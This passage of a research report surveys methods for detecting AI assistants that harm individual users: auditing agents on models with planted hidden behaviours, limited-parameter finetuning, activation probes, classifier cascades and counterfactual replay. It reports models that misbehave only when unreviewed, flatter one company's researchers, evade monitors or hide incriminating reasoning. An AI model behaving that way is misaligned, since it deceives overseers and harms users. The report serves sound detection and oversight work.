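The agent often failed to use its tools well. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Other tools misled it. For example, the honesty tool often made models confess to problems they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

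This last result may be due more to the particular tool than to the approach. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a different way of steering models toward honesty on half of the AuditBench models. These had learned their hidden behavior from documents describing it, which generally makes them easier to audit. The agent found the behavior in about 83% to 91% of cases with the new method, compared with 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool.

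One of the 14 behaviors, called contextual optimism, closely resembles harmful targeting. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An agent with ordinary chat access rarely found this behavior, and tools that examine the model's internal activity didn't help. An agent that used user sampling with a helper model found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model wrote messages as a user, it often invented people who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

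This is the most encouraging result for detecting tailored harm, because the model generated the user that the audit lacked. But half of the second version's training conversations demonstrated the hidden behavior, while only 2% of users in the therapy experiment were susceptible. A chatbot trained as in that experiment might seldom generate a susceptible user when prompted to write one. Both versions had also received the weaker form of training against confession.

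The agent did much worse on models that had learned from example conversations and then gone through the stronger form of training, which used KTO. Across all tools, it succeeded only 22.2% of the time on these models, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These lower figures are probably more relevant to chatbots that learn from user feedback, because those chatbots also learn from conversations rather than from documents about themselves.

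Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models may be easier to audit than a model whose problems emerged gradually, because narrow training like theirs leaves recognizable traces. They also don't know which of their training methods best represents future commercial models. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

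### Testing how easily a model learns the behavior

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behavior, but let the training change only a small, random fraction of its parameters, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context should need a smaller change to show it everywhere than a model without it. The auditor doesn't have to know the hidden context, because the examples leave it out.

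The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on a few hundred examples while changing only part of its parameters, and have an LLM judge score how strongly it then shows the behavior.
2. Repeat the training without the restriction, and divide the first score by the second.
3. Compare the result with that of a similar model believed not to have the behavior, or with the same model's result for unrelated behaviors.

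The comparison is necessary because almost any model will learn almost any behavior with enough training. If the training can change too many parameters, models with and without the hidden behavior look the same, and if it can change too few, neither kind of model learns anything.

The researchers trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One omitted obvious safety warnings, for example, and another approved of faulty reasoning. Ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behavior couldn't distinguish these models from harmless ones. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five cases, although for the model that left tasks unfinished, the difference was clearest when training could change more of the parameters. When the researchers had only unrelated behaviors for comparison, rather than a harmless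 model, the method clearly identified the right behavior in four of the five cases.

The researchers then tried seven smaller AuditBench models, including one with contextual optimism. This time, the training examples were merely related to the hidden behavior. The examples for contextual optimism showed an assistant endorsing something despite evidence against it. All seven models learned from the examples more readily than the original model did, most clearly when the training could change 10% to 20% of the parameters. But the researchers had screened 13 models and kept the seven that showed their hidden behavior clearly enough, so the method may do worse on subtler cases.

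The method also worked on behaviors that nobody had deliberately added. An earlier large search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. After training on 5% of the parameters, the model reached 64% of its full score for these false claims and 0% for the other two behaviors.

A company could use this method to check a chatbot trained on user feedback. It would take the versions from before and after that training, train both on examples of encouraging drug use that include no information about the user, and see whether the later version learned faster. The company would already have both versions, so it wouldn't need to find a comparable model elsewhere. Outside auditors usually lack the necessary access, although Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could adapt their existing fine-tuning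 services to provide it.

The auditor still has to suspect the behavior and supply examples of it. Kane and colleagues tested few behaviors, and they don't know how closely the examples must match the hidden behavior. They also haven't measured how often the method misses a hidden behavior or wrongly reports one, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Even a correct result would not identify the context that triggers the behavior. The company would know that its chatbot was inclined to encourage drug use, but not which users it encouraged or how many.

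## Judging each conversation on its own

Per-interaction monitoring judges each conversation or message on its own content, so it can flag a harm that happens only once. It runs on real traffic, which includes the affected user's conversation. AI companies already run such monitors on a large scale, mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### What the monitors read

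A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned to output a harm score instead of a reply. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples based on a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. The 2025 version used one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips that reviews how companies screen their traffic, reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) based its cost estimate on the lengths of 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges from real traffic.

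An answer can look harmless without the question that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer as Claude writes it, together with the conversation so far.

LLM judges are usually general-purpose models that rate a conversation against a policy. Developers can change what a judge looks for by rewriting its instructions. A judge can also read the monitored model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not reveal a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

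An activation probe doesn't read text. As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers called activations, and the probe turns these into a harm score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In an earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier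 2% the size of the main model.

### Measured detection rates

In December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers of the time with an LLM judge that rated how concerning each conversation was. They averaged both measures within each Clio cluster and found a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a cluster about extremely violent and sexual novels. The classifiers also wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

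Averaging by cluster can hide disagreements about single conversations, and the researchers treated the judge's ratings as correct. But the comparison shows how aggregate analysis can improve per-interaction monitors. A low flag rate across a cluster points to a gap in the classifier, which would look like an isolated error in a single missed role-play.

Newer measurements come from Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. These researchers at Reflection AI, an AI developer, trained a probe on their company's model Beam. Unlike a linear probe, theirs carries information forward from earlier in the conversation. They tested it on 6,282 recorded sessions, most of them long and involving AI agents that used software tools. Of these, 2,828 contained harmful cyber activity. Using separate data, they set each monitor's thresholds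 to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions:

| Monitor | Harmful sessions caught, 1% setting | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions caught, 5% setting | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 80.2% | 0.98% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash as judge | 73.3% | 1.33% | 90.7% | 5.27% |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 64.9% | 1.22% | 92.6% | 5.85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judge | 40.1% | 0.46% | 85.8% | 4.75% |

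The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on about a million labeled passages of similar material, while the judges were general-purpose models that rated each passage once. The labels also came from a more elaborate LLM judge, so these rates measure agreement with that judge rather than with human experts. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92% of harmful sessions from the researchers' synthetic campaign but 73% of those from real deployments.

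At the 5% setting, the probe also raised its first alarm after the first harmful passage in 795 of the 2,828 harmful sessions. A late alarm can still lead to an investigation, but it may not prevent the harm.

The probe caught most of the attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, the probe cut the share that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt.

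A good average score doesn't guarantee useful alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested two monitors with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935, where 1 is perfect. With thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms, they caught only 64% and 72% of cases. Another monitor, with an AUC of 0.922, caught none of 38 cases at that setting, though 38 was slightly below the minimum Gao had set for a reliable test. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms allowed 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data.

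Gao also points out that a false positive rate per step doesn't determine the rate for a whole task. If a monitor checks each of an agent's 50 steps and has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39%

A developer who reports only the 1% would greatly understate how often the monitor interrupts harmless work.

### Why most alarms are false

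Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It raises about 10,090 alarms, and 90 of them, or about one in 112, are for harmful conversations. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, they need about 840 hours to find those 90 conversations.

Tailoring doesn't make this arithmetic worse. A monitor that recognizes harmful advice can catch 50 cases, each with a different pretext, as easily as 50 copies of one case, although the varied cases it correctly flags may have little in common.

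The false positive rate also depends on what people use the AI for. At the 1% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions but 2% of 750 harmless cybersecurity questions. Across 10 million conversations, those rates would produce about 9,000 and 200,000 false alarms. A monitor for dangerous medical advice would probably have a false positive rate closer to 2%, because sound advice about stopping a medicine can look much like harmful advice.

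### Adding a second check

A company can send only the flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate monitor. In the example above, this second monitor would read 0.1% of the traffic, so even if it cost 100 times as much per conversation as the first, it would raise the total cost by only about 10%.

Suppose the second check catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The result depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first:

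| Second check's mistakes | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the first check's | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Agrees with every alarm from the first check | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The second check can't recover the ten harmful conversations that the first one missed. A company could lower the first check's threshold so that it catches 99% of harmful conversations but also flags 5% of harmless ones. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, together they would then catch 89 harmful conversations instead of 81, but raise about 5,000 false alarms instead of 100.

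Cunningham and colleagues' final system uses a linear probe as the first check. In a trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The researchers compared it with three earlier designs, all aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

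| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in computing overhead, which Anthropic estimates at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, according to *Exstill*. The refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the older design in the same comparison, a much smaller improvement than the 0.38% reported in 2025 would suggest. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate can't be higher than that, but a 0.05% refusal rate still means 5,000 refusals in 10 million queries.

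The evidence on vulnerabilities is weaker. Testers found only one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared how their monitors ranked about 7,000 exchanges from attempted jailbreaks. The rankings from the probe and a text classifier were less alike than those from two text classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. A probe therefore seems to complement a text classifier well. But these exchanges came from people trying to get harmful answers, so they provide little evidence about whether the two monitors wrongly flag the same ordinary exchanges.

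Two monitors can also miss the same problems because of how developers train them. The probe in that experiment learned from another classifier's scores, and the Reflection AI probe learned from an LLM judge's labels. If the labeling model marks polite but bad advice as harmless, a probe trained on its labels will probably do the same.

Google DeepMind's version relies on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margin of error was wide. They also report that a combination of the two can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers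 changed the probes' design. This work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini to detect cyber misuse. The study covered only what users wrote, so it doesn't show whether such a system would detect bad advice from the assistant.

For biological risks, OpenAI has described a fast classifier that picks out relevant topics, followed by a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the answer. *Exstill* reports that this system covers all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models. Selecting by topic works for biology, but it wouldn't work for detecting an assistant that misleads susceptible users on any subject.

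OpenAI uses more stages to monitor its own models for misbehavior. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally a human response. That system covers internal use, but OpenAI based its external monitoring of Astra on it. The external monitoring runs whenever the model uses tools, at "significant compute cost" according to the system card.

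Probes take little compute, but they can still slow a service down. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues' probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own. Sharing also raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it.

### What one conversation can't show

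Whether these monitors catch tailored harm depends largely on whether the advice would be bad for anyone or only for this user. The therapy chatbot told Mateo to yell at his staff and family more often, which is bad advice for anyone, so a judge could recognize it without knowing why the chatbot chose him.

The nurse's low salary figure, by contrast, is a plausible answer to a reasonable question, and the problem appears only when it is compared with the figures other nurses are given. Even a judge with her full profile would still need the right figure for someone with her experience to detect the problem.

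Other advice is harmful because of a fact about the user, such as an illness that makes a common medicine dangerous. A judge that receives only the current conversation may lack that fact if the assistant took it from memory. Giving the judge the user's profile can help. In tests by Kempermann and colleagues, a judge rated the same answers much less safe once it had a vulnerable user's profile.

A probe may have an advantage here, because the activations already reflect any profile and memories in the prompt. But developers would have to train it for this purpose. Alfano and colleagues note that each new category of harm needs its own training data and evaluations, and a clear policy. A policy on advice that is wrong for one particular person is much harder to write than a policy on requests for help building a weapon.

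Judging each conversation on its own can also miss harm that builds up over many sessions. An assistant might encourage someone to distrust their family a little more each week without any single conversation being bad enough to flag. The Reflection AI probe keeps a running state within a conversation but resets it to zero for the next one, so it would not take earlier weeks into account.

Adding up a user's scores over time could help detect tailored behavior, but only if the behavior raises the scores of individual conversations at least slightly. If conversations score 0.3 standard deviations above normal on average and vary independently, the total after n conversations will average 0.3 × √n standard deviations above normal. After 100 conversations that is 3 standard deviations, but about 1,350 of every million unaffected users would score at least that high by chance.

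OpenAI has begun to combine information in this way. Its safety context brings together safety signals from several conversations, and OpenAI tested it on difficult cases involving self-harm and violence, where a single message typically doesn't reveal the user's intent. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI also paused the model's internal use and rebuilt its monitoring around whole sequences of actions, so that monitors now also assess what outcome a sequence is working toward. These systems are designed to detect dangerous users and agents that exceed their instructions. Detecting an assistant that gradually gives one person worse advice would require different signals.

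Some misuse is visible only across accounts. Clio found a search-engine spam network in which no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules. A perfect monitor that judged each conversation separately would have correctly passed them all, so better accuracy could not have exposed the network.

Per-interaction and aggregate methods therefore miss different cases. If an assistant tells five people to stop a prescribed medicine, clustering will probably group their conversations with a thousand others and miss them, but a monitor that recognizes dangerous medical advice could flag all five. Clustering does catch the spam network, which the monitor misses. The nurse's case can escape both, because her answer looks normal on its own and clustering groups it with other conversations about salaries.

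### Privacy and conversations that nobody keeps

Automated screening software examines everyone's conversations, including those about illness, divorce or debt. Whether staff also read them depends largely on the number of false alarms. If they opened all 10,090 flagged conversations in the earlier example, they would read about 10,000 in which nothing was wrong. A second check that makes unrelated mistakes would cut that to about 100, which protects users' privacy as well as saving work.

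False alarms affect some users more than others. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's classifiers flagged résumés because résumés contain so much personal information, which can resemble the tracking of individuals that Anthropic prohibits. If so, some of the most private conversations are among the most likely to reach a reviewer by mistake.

A probe can produce its score without anyone storing the text, but staff still need the text to check an alarm. Finding harm to a particular user takes more information, because the judge may need the user's memories and medical details as well as the conversation. A company can limit that access to automated judges, but a person eventually has to check their findings.

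Some customers have agreements that the provider won't retain their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues excluded certain accounts from Clio, including those of trusted organizations with such agreements, even in safety investigations. A monitor that scores each answer as the model writes it could still work for these accounts, since it doesn't need a stored copy. But once the text is gone, nobody at the provider can check whether an alarm was right or compare the conversation with similar ones. If a user complains a month later, the user may have the only record of what the assistant told them.

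## Testing one user's case by replaying the request

Monitoring and clustering can both miss a case like the nurse's, but the company can produce the repetition a detector needs from her request alone. It can put her question to the same model twenty times with her stored memory attached and twenty times without it. If the figures are consistently lower with the memory, the memory is lowering them.

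Counterfactual replay means running the same request again with the user context removed or changed and comparing the answers. The two versions of Mateo allowed the same kind of comparison because they differed only in the traits in his memory field.

### How to run a replay

A replay has five steps:

1. Save the exact model version, system prompt and settings, along with all the user context that the software gave the model.
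2. Choose the conditions. The basic two are the full user context and no user context. A third changes one trait, such as the year the nurse arrived.
3. Generate k answers in each condition.
4. Shuffle the answers and have a judge score each one without knowing which condition it came from.
5. Compare the scores.

The replayed answers have to vary as they would for real users. If developers make the model choose its most likely words every time, five replays will produce nearly identical answers, which provide little more evidence than one.

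The judge can still have the user's profile, but it should have the same profile when scoring every answer, including those the model wrote without the profile.

The condition with full context also checks whether the replay matches the original setting. If the harmful answer never recurs, it may have been a rare accident, or the replay may not match. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar check on a large scale, replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, so any difference from live traffic had to come from the replay rather than from a change of model. They calculated that with a perfectly faithful setting, their largest forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

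Removing a user's memory profile from a request can also remove an instruction to personalize the response. Jain and colleagues found that overly agreeable advice increased much more when models received students' memory profiles than when they received the raw chats those profiles were drawn from: by 45% versus 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 33% versus 2% for Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profiles, may matter more than the information. A careful replay would therefore include a condition that keeps this instruction but replaces the user's profile with a neutral one.

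### How many answers a replay needs

Suppose all five answers with the user's memory are harmful, and none of the five without it are. If the memory made no difference, any five of the ten answers would be equally likely to be the harmful ones. There are 252 ways to choose five answers out of ten, and only one selects all five answers with the memory, so the one-sided exact probability of this result is 1 in 252.

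Fisher's exact test extends this to less perfect splits. If H of the 2k answers are harmful, and x of those come from the memory condition, the probability of a split at least this uneven is the sum, for every i from x up to the smaller of k and H, of

C(k, i) × C(k, H − i) / C(2k, H)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

A probability of 1 in 252 is good evidence when one user has complained and the company tests that user's case. It is much weaker when the company scans everyone. The table shows the result when every answer with memory is harmful and none without it are:

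| Answers per condition | Exact probability | False alarms among a million unaffected users |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 252 | about 4,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 12,870 | 78 |
| 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 5 |
| 12 | 1 in 2,704,156 | 0.4 |

The last column gives a worst case, in which half of every user's answers are harmful and only their placement is random. If 5% of answers are harmful with or without memory, a split of five to none occurs by chance for only about one user in four million. But the company rarely knows this rate for each user and request, so the worst case is safer to use.

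Requiring a perfect split would miss many real cases. A judge that overlooks 15% of harmful answers has only a 14% chance of marking all twelve. The harm may also be inconsistent, as in the therapy experiments with subtle cues, where 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful. Eight more answers per condition make up for that inconsistency, because with 20 answers per condition, the chance of a 15-to-none split occurring by chance is about 1 in 2.6 million.

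Weak effects take many more answers to detect. If a memory raises the rate of harmful answers from zero to 5%, the company needs about 130 answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if it tests only one user at 5% significance.

The nurse's case requires comparing numbers. In the earlier example with volunteers, where answers had a standard deviation of $5,000, detecting a $3,000 difference took 44 nurses in each group. Repeated answers to one nurse should vary less than answers to different nurses. If their standard deviation is $2,000, about eight answers per condition give the same 80% chance of detecting that difference.

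A company that tolerates some false alarms also needs fewer answers. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Jain and colleagues used for their comparisons, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. If a scan of a million users flags 1,000 and the company accepts 5% of those flags being false, each flagged user's probability must be at most 1 in 20,000, which nine answers per condition can achieve.

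### The computing cost

Replaying a request twelve times in each of the two conditions produces 24 extra answers, each of which must be judged. If a typical user sends 100 requests a month and the company replays one request per user, it generates 24% more answers. Testing only 1% of users reduces the increase to 0.24%.

A 1% sample of a service's 1.2 billion users is 12 million people. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would affect about 120 of them, while chance would produce at most four or five false alarms. Far more of the flags would be correct than with the detector in the opening section, where only one in 1,100 was. But this assumes that the company replays a request that triggers the harm. If only one in 50 of an affected user's requests triggers it, replaying one random request per user would detect the harm in only two or three of the 120 cases.

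The company can save more by generating the answers with memory first and stopping if the first three are harmless. Most users then need three answers instead of 24. If 75% of an affected user's answers are harmful, stopping early misses fewer than 2% of cases. It can't add false alarms, because it only clears users. It wouldn't work for the nurse, since none of her answers is harmful on its own.

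The company could also replay only the conversations that a monitor has flagged. The 10,090 alarms in the previous section's example would require about 240,000 answers. If the monitor had mistaken sound medical advice for dangerous advice, a judge might make the same mistake in both conditions, and the comparison would cancel it out. The comparison would also miss harm that every user receives, but aggregate detection is well suited to finding that.

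### Separating the profile from retrieved memories

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with PRISK, a method that shows how to trace a difference in behavior to part of the user context. It runs each question under four conditions: no user context, a profile only, retrieved memories only, and both.

The cause is sometimes clear, as when Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant personal details fell from 100 to 12.0 with a profile but only to 99.6 with memories. For keeping a balanced view, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by 35 points with a profile, 28 with memories and 79 with both, which is more than the two separate drops combined. GPT-5.4's score fell by 66 points with a profile, 3 with memories and 56 with both, so adding memories to the profile reduced the drop by 10 points.

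Across 800 ratings of sycophancy, the profile lowered the judge's five-point score by 2.08 on average and memories lowered it by 0.56. Together they lowered it by about 2.31, less than the sum of their separate effects. An auditor therefore can't reliably predict the combined effect from the separate ones, or tell from the combined effect which of the two to fix.

When both the profile and memories are present, PRISK's software uses the profile as well as the question to search for relevant memories. It may then retrieve different passages than it does without the profile, which complicates the comparison. A company replaying one user's case can avoid this problem by saving the passages the model originally received and reusing them.

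### Comparing answers to protect a hidden profile

Research on privacy also provides evidence that this comparison isolates the influence of user context. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that deal with outsiders on a user's behalf. Their test program asked the assistants ordinary questions and inferred the user's hidden profile from the assistants' choices. For example, if an assistant picks vegetarian restaurants and later vegetarian catering, though nobody mentioned diet, its user is probably vegetarian.

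The researchers tested three defenses, allowing up to 16 follow-up questions. They scored how well the inferred facts matched the stored ones, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Defense | Average match |
|---|---|
| Check whether each response is appropriate to disclose | 0.32 |
| Consider how the other party could use each response | 0.44 |
| Compare each choice with the one made without personalization, and withhold choices once enough evidence accumulates | 0.19 |

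Screening single responses left 65% and 90% of the exposure measured with no defense. The third defense relied mainly on the comparison. In a smaller test, removing the comparison raised the match from 0.18 to 0.24, while removing the record of earlier requests raised it only to 0.19. The assistant also did worse on all four benchmarks without the comparison, because the defense then suppressed content about the user whether or not personalization had changed the choice.

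The results are mixed. On one benchmark, the disclosure check protected the profile about as well. Removing the comparison also seemed to make the inferred facts less useful for predicting the assistant's later choices, although the margins of error overlap. The full defense made assistants less useful because many of the choices it withheld were good personalization. Li and colleagues measured leaks of personal information rather than bad advice, so their study supports using the comparison to find the influence of user context, but not to test for harm.

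Replays can also expose private information. Anyone who sees that the suggested restaurants are vegetarian only when the memory is attached learns what the memory contains. Salha-Galvan and Xu point out that a calendar entry, an earlier chat and later recommendations may each look harmless but together reveal that someone is having medical treatment. A company can run the comparison internally and give outside auditors only the scores, but a score can still reveal that a user's medical answers depend on something in their profile. Differential privacy can't solve this because it would hide the result that a test of one user is meant to produce.

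### Running safety tests inside each user's memory

A company can also ask the AI standard test questions with a user's memory attached, instead of replaying that user's requests. In an online discussion of the therapy experiment, a reader asked whether developers could do this for every user and repeat it after a set number of memory changes.

The researchers replied that such tests could probably be cheap enough to run periodically for all users. They expected the tests to detect some harmful behavior but probably not all of it, because an LLM judge had failed to block the harm in some of their own settings. Tests with very long conversations attached could become expensive, though the researchers thought they would still cost little compared with the conversations themselves.

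Testing with standard questions doesn't require anyone's private requests, and the company can generate the no-memory answers once and reuse them for every user. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the model answers 2% of them harmfully without memory. If an unaffected user's memory doesn't change that rate, the chance of 12 or more harmful answers is less than one in a million. But the test would miss an assistant that misleads someone only about medicines if just three of the questions are about medicines. Harmless memories might also shift the rate slightly, causing more false alarms.

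*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests one memory at a time, before the assistant stores it. In the paper's example, a user looks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant wrongly notes that the user is vegetarian. Weeks later, it refuses to help the user find a steakhouse for their own birthday. To prevent such errors, the system writes three requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where circumstances have changed and using it could be a mistake. It answers each request with and without the memory. One judge compares the answers without seeing the memory, and another decides whether the memory caused the difference.

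This test takes at least 14 model calls per memory. On 1,079 candidate memories, the system agreed with users' decisions about what to store 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 72% it would have achieved by storing everything. It rejected 39% of the memories that users didn't want stored, including 59% of the outdated ones but 13% of those applied in the wrong context. Replacing the underlying Qwen model with GPT-5.6 Sol improved the results, and the reported averages imply that the system then rejected about 55% of unwanted memories.

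Zhang and colleagues generated only one answer per condition, so a chance difference could look like an effect of the memory. The judge that checks for causation evidently helps, since accuracy fell to 55% without it. More answers per condition might help too, but not when a test request fails to trigger the problem.

### Which differences are acceptable

A child and a doctor who ask about the same medicine should get different answers. A replay would correctly show that their profiles caused the difference, so the company also needs a standard for which differences are acceptable.

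*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for the misuse of long-term memory, instructs its judge to accept changes in style, tone or format, but to count changing "facts, morals, or epistemic truth" to suit a user's bias as sycophancy. The judge must also treat using a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life as a fault, unless it materially improves the answer or the user asks for it. *Memadapter* (2026) reproduces these instructions.

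This rule works for flattery but is incomplete for advice. The doctor should get more detail as well as different wording, and a user's illness can rightly change which medicine the assistant suggests. Facts about the world should stay the same in every condition, but recommendations may change if something about the user justifies it. For example, the assistant shouldn't deny a drug interaction because the user dislikes hearing about it, but it should warn a patient who takes both drugs.

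A stricter standard would require the company to name the trait that justifies each difference, which an auditor can then test with a replay. If the company says the nurse's figure is lower because she has less experience, the auditor can give both versions of her the same experience and change only the year she arrived. If the gap remains, experience doesn't explain it.

Asking people which answer they prefer can't replace such a standard. The susceptible users in the therapy experiment, for example, preferred the harmful answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the researchers told the models to personalize more aggressively, the share preferring memory fell to 34.6%. So the answer without memory is a reasonable baseline, but neither version is right by default.

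### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI researchers looked for bias by replaying ChatGPT users' real requests with only the user's name changed (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*). Random variation can make some pairs of answers look stereotyped and others look like the reverse, so the researchers subtracted the reverse cases. They found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs for random English requests. For requests to write a story, the rate for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%.

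The results can depend on small details of wording. One request for five simple projects produced suggestions that leaned toward education or engineering depending on the user's name. Replacing "5" with "some" made the suggestions the same for both names. An auditor should therefore replay a few rewordings of a request before concluding whether a memory generally causes harm.

Williams and colleagues keep the conversation and change the model, which is the reverse of a counterfactual replay. Their work helps answer the concern that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of live ones and almost all traditional test cases.

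Those figures apply to replays that keep the user's messages. Removing the memory could make a request look more like a test question. A model that behaves better in tests might then give better answers for that reason alone, and the company would wrongly conclude that the memory's contents had caused the worse ones. The neutral profile described earlier reduces this risk. OpenAI also removes identifying information before replaying conversations, which may include the detail that triggers the tailoring.

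Long conversations are harder to replay because, as Eloundou and colleagues note, a different first answer might have changed the user's later messages. The company can keep the transcript and replay only the latest answer, but the memory may already have shaped the assistant's earlier replies. Deleting the memory would then leave some of its influence in the transcript, so the test may underestimate its effect. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but they were estimating rates across many conversations, not an assistant's gradual effect on one person.

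Assistants that use tools are harder to test this way, because a replay could send an email twice, and the files or websites involved may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions. They gave it the original session, a matching copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to other services. A second model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 11.6% without these aids. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses less information, re-creating coding sessions from the user's first message and having a judge compare them with the originals. For a personal assistant, a faithful replay might need the user's inbox and calendar as they were that day.

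### Who has the information to run a replay

Usually only the provider has everything needed to replay a request. Users may be able to export their chats, but an export doesn't normally include the system prompt or the passages the software retrieved for each answer. An outside researcher could give an exported history to the same model, but Jain and colleagues found that the form in which a model receives the history can greatly change the result. Public collections are a poor substitute. Jain and colleagues note that WildChat averages only 2.5 conversation turns per user.

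Users can run a rough version of this test themselves by asking the same question several times with memory on and off. But the assistant may remember earlier attempts, which would affect later answers, and the company may update the model partway through.

A provider could avoid both problems by offering the replay as a feature. The user would choose an answer, and the provider would generate several new answers with the stored memory and several without it. It would use the same model version and save none of the new answers to memory. This would reveal the profile only to the person it describes. The nurse could see whether her salary figure depended on her stored memory. But the provider would control what the feature replayed, so a regulator would need to verify the feature using accounts whose stored memories the regulator had written.
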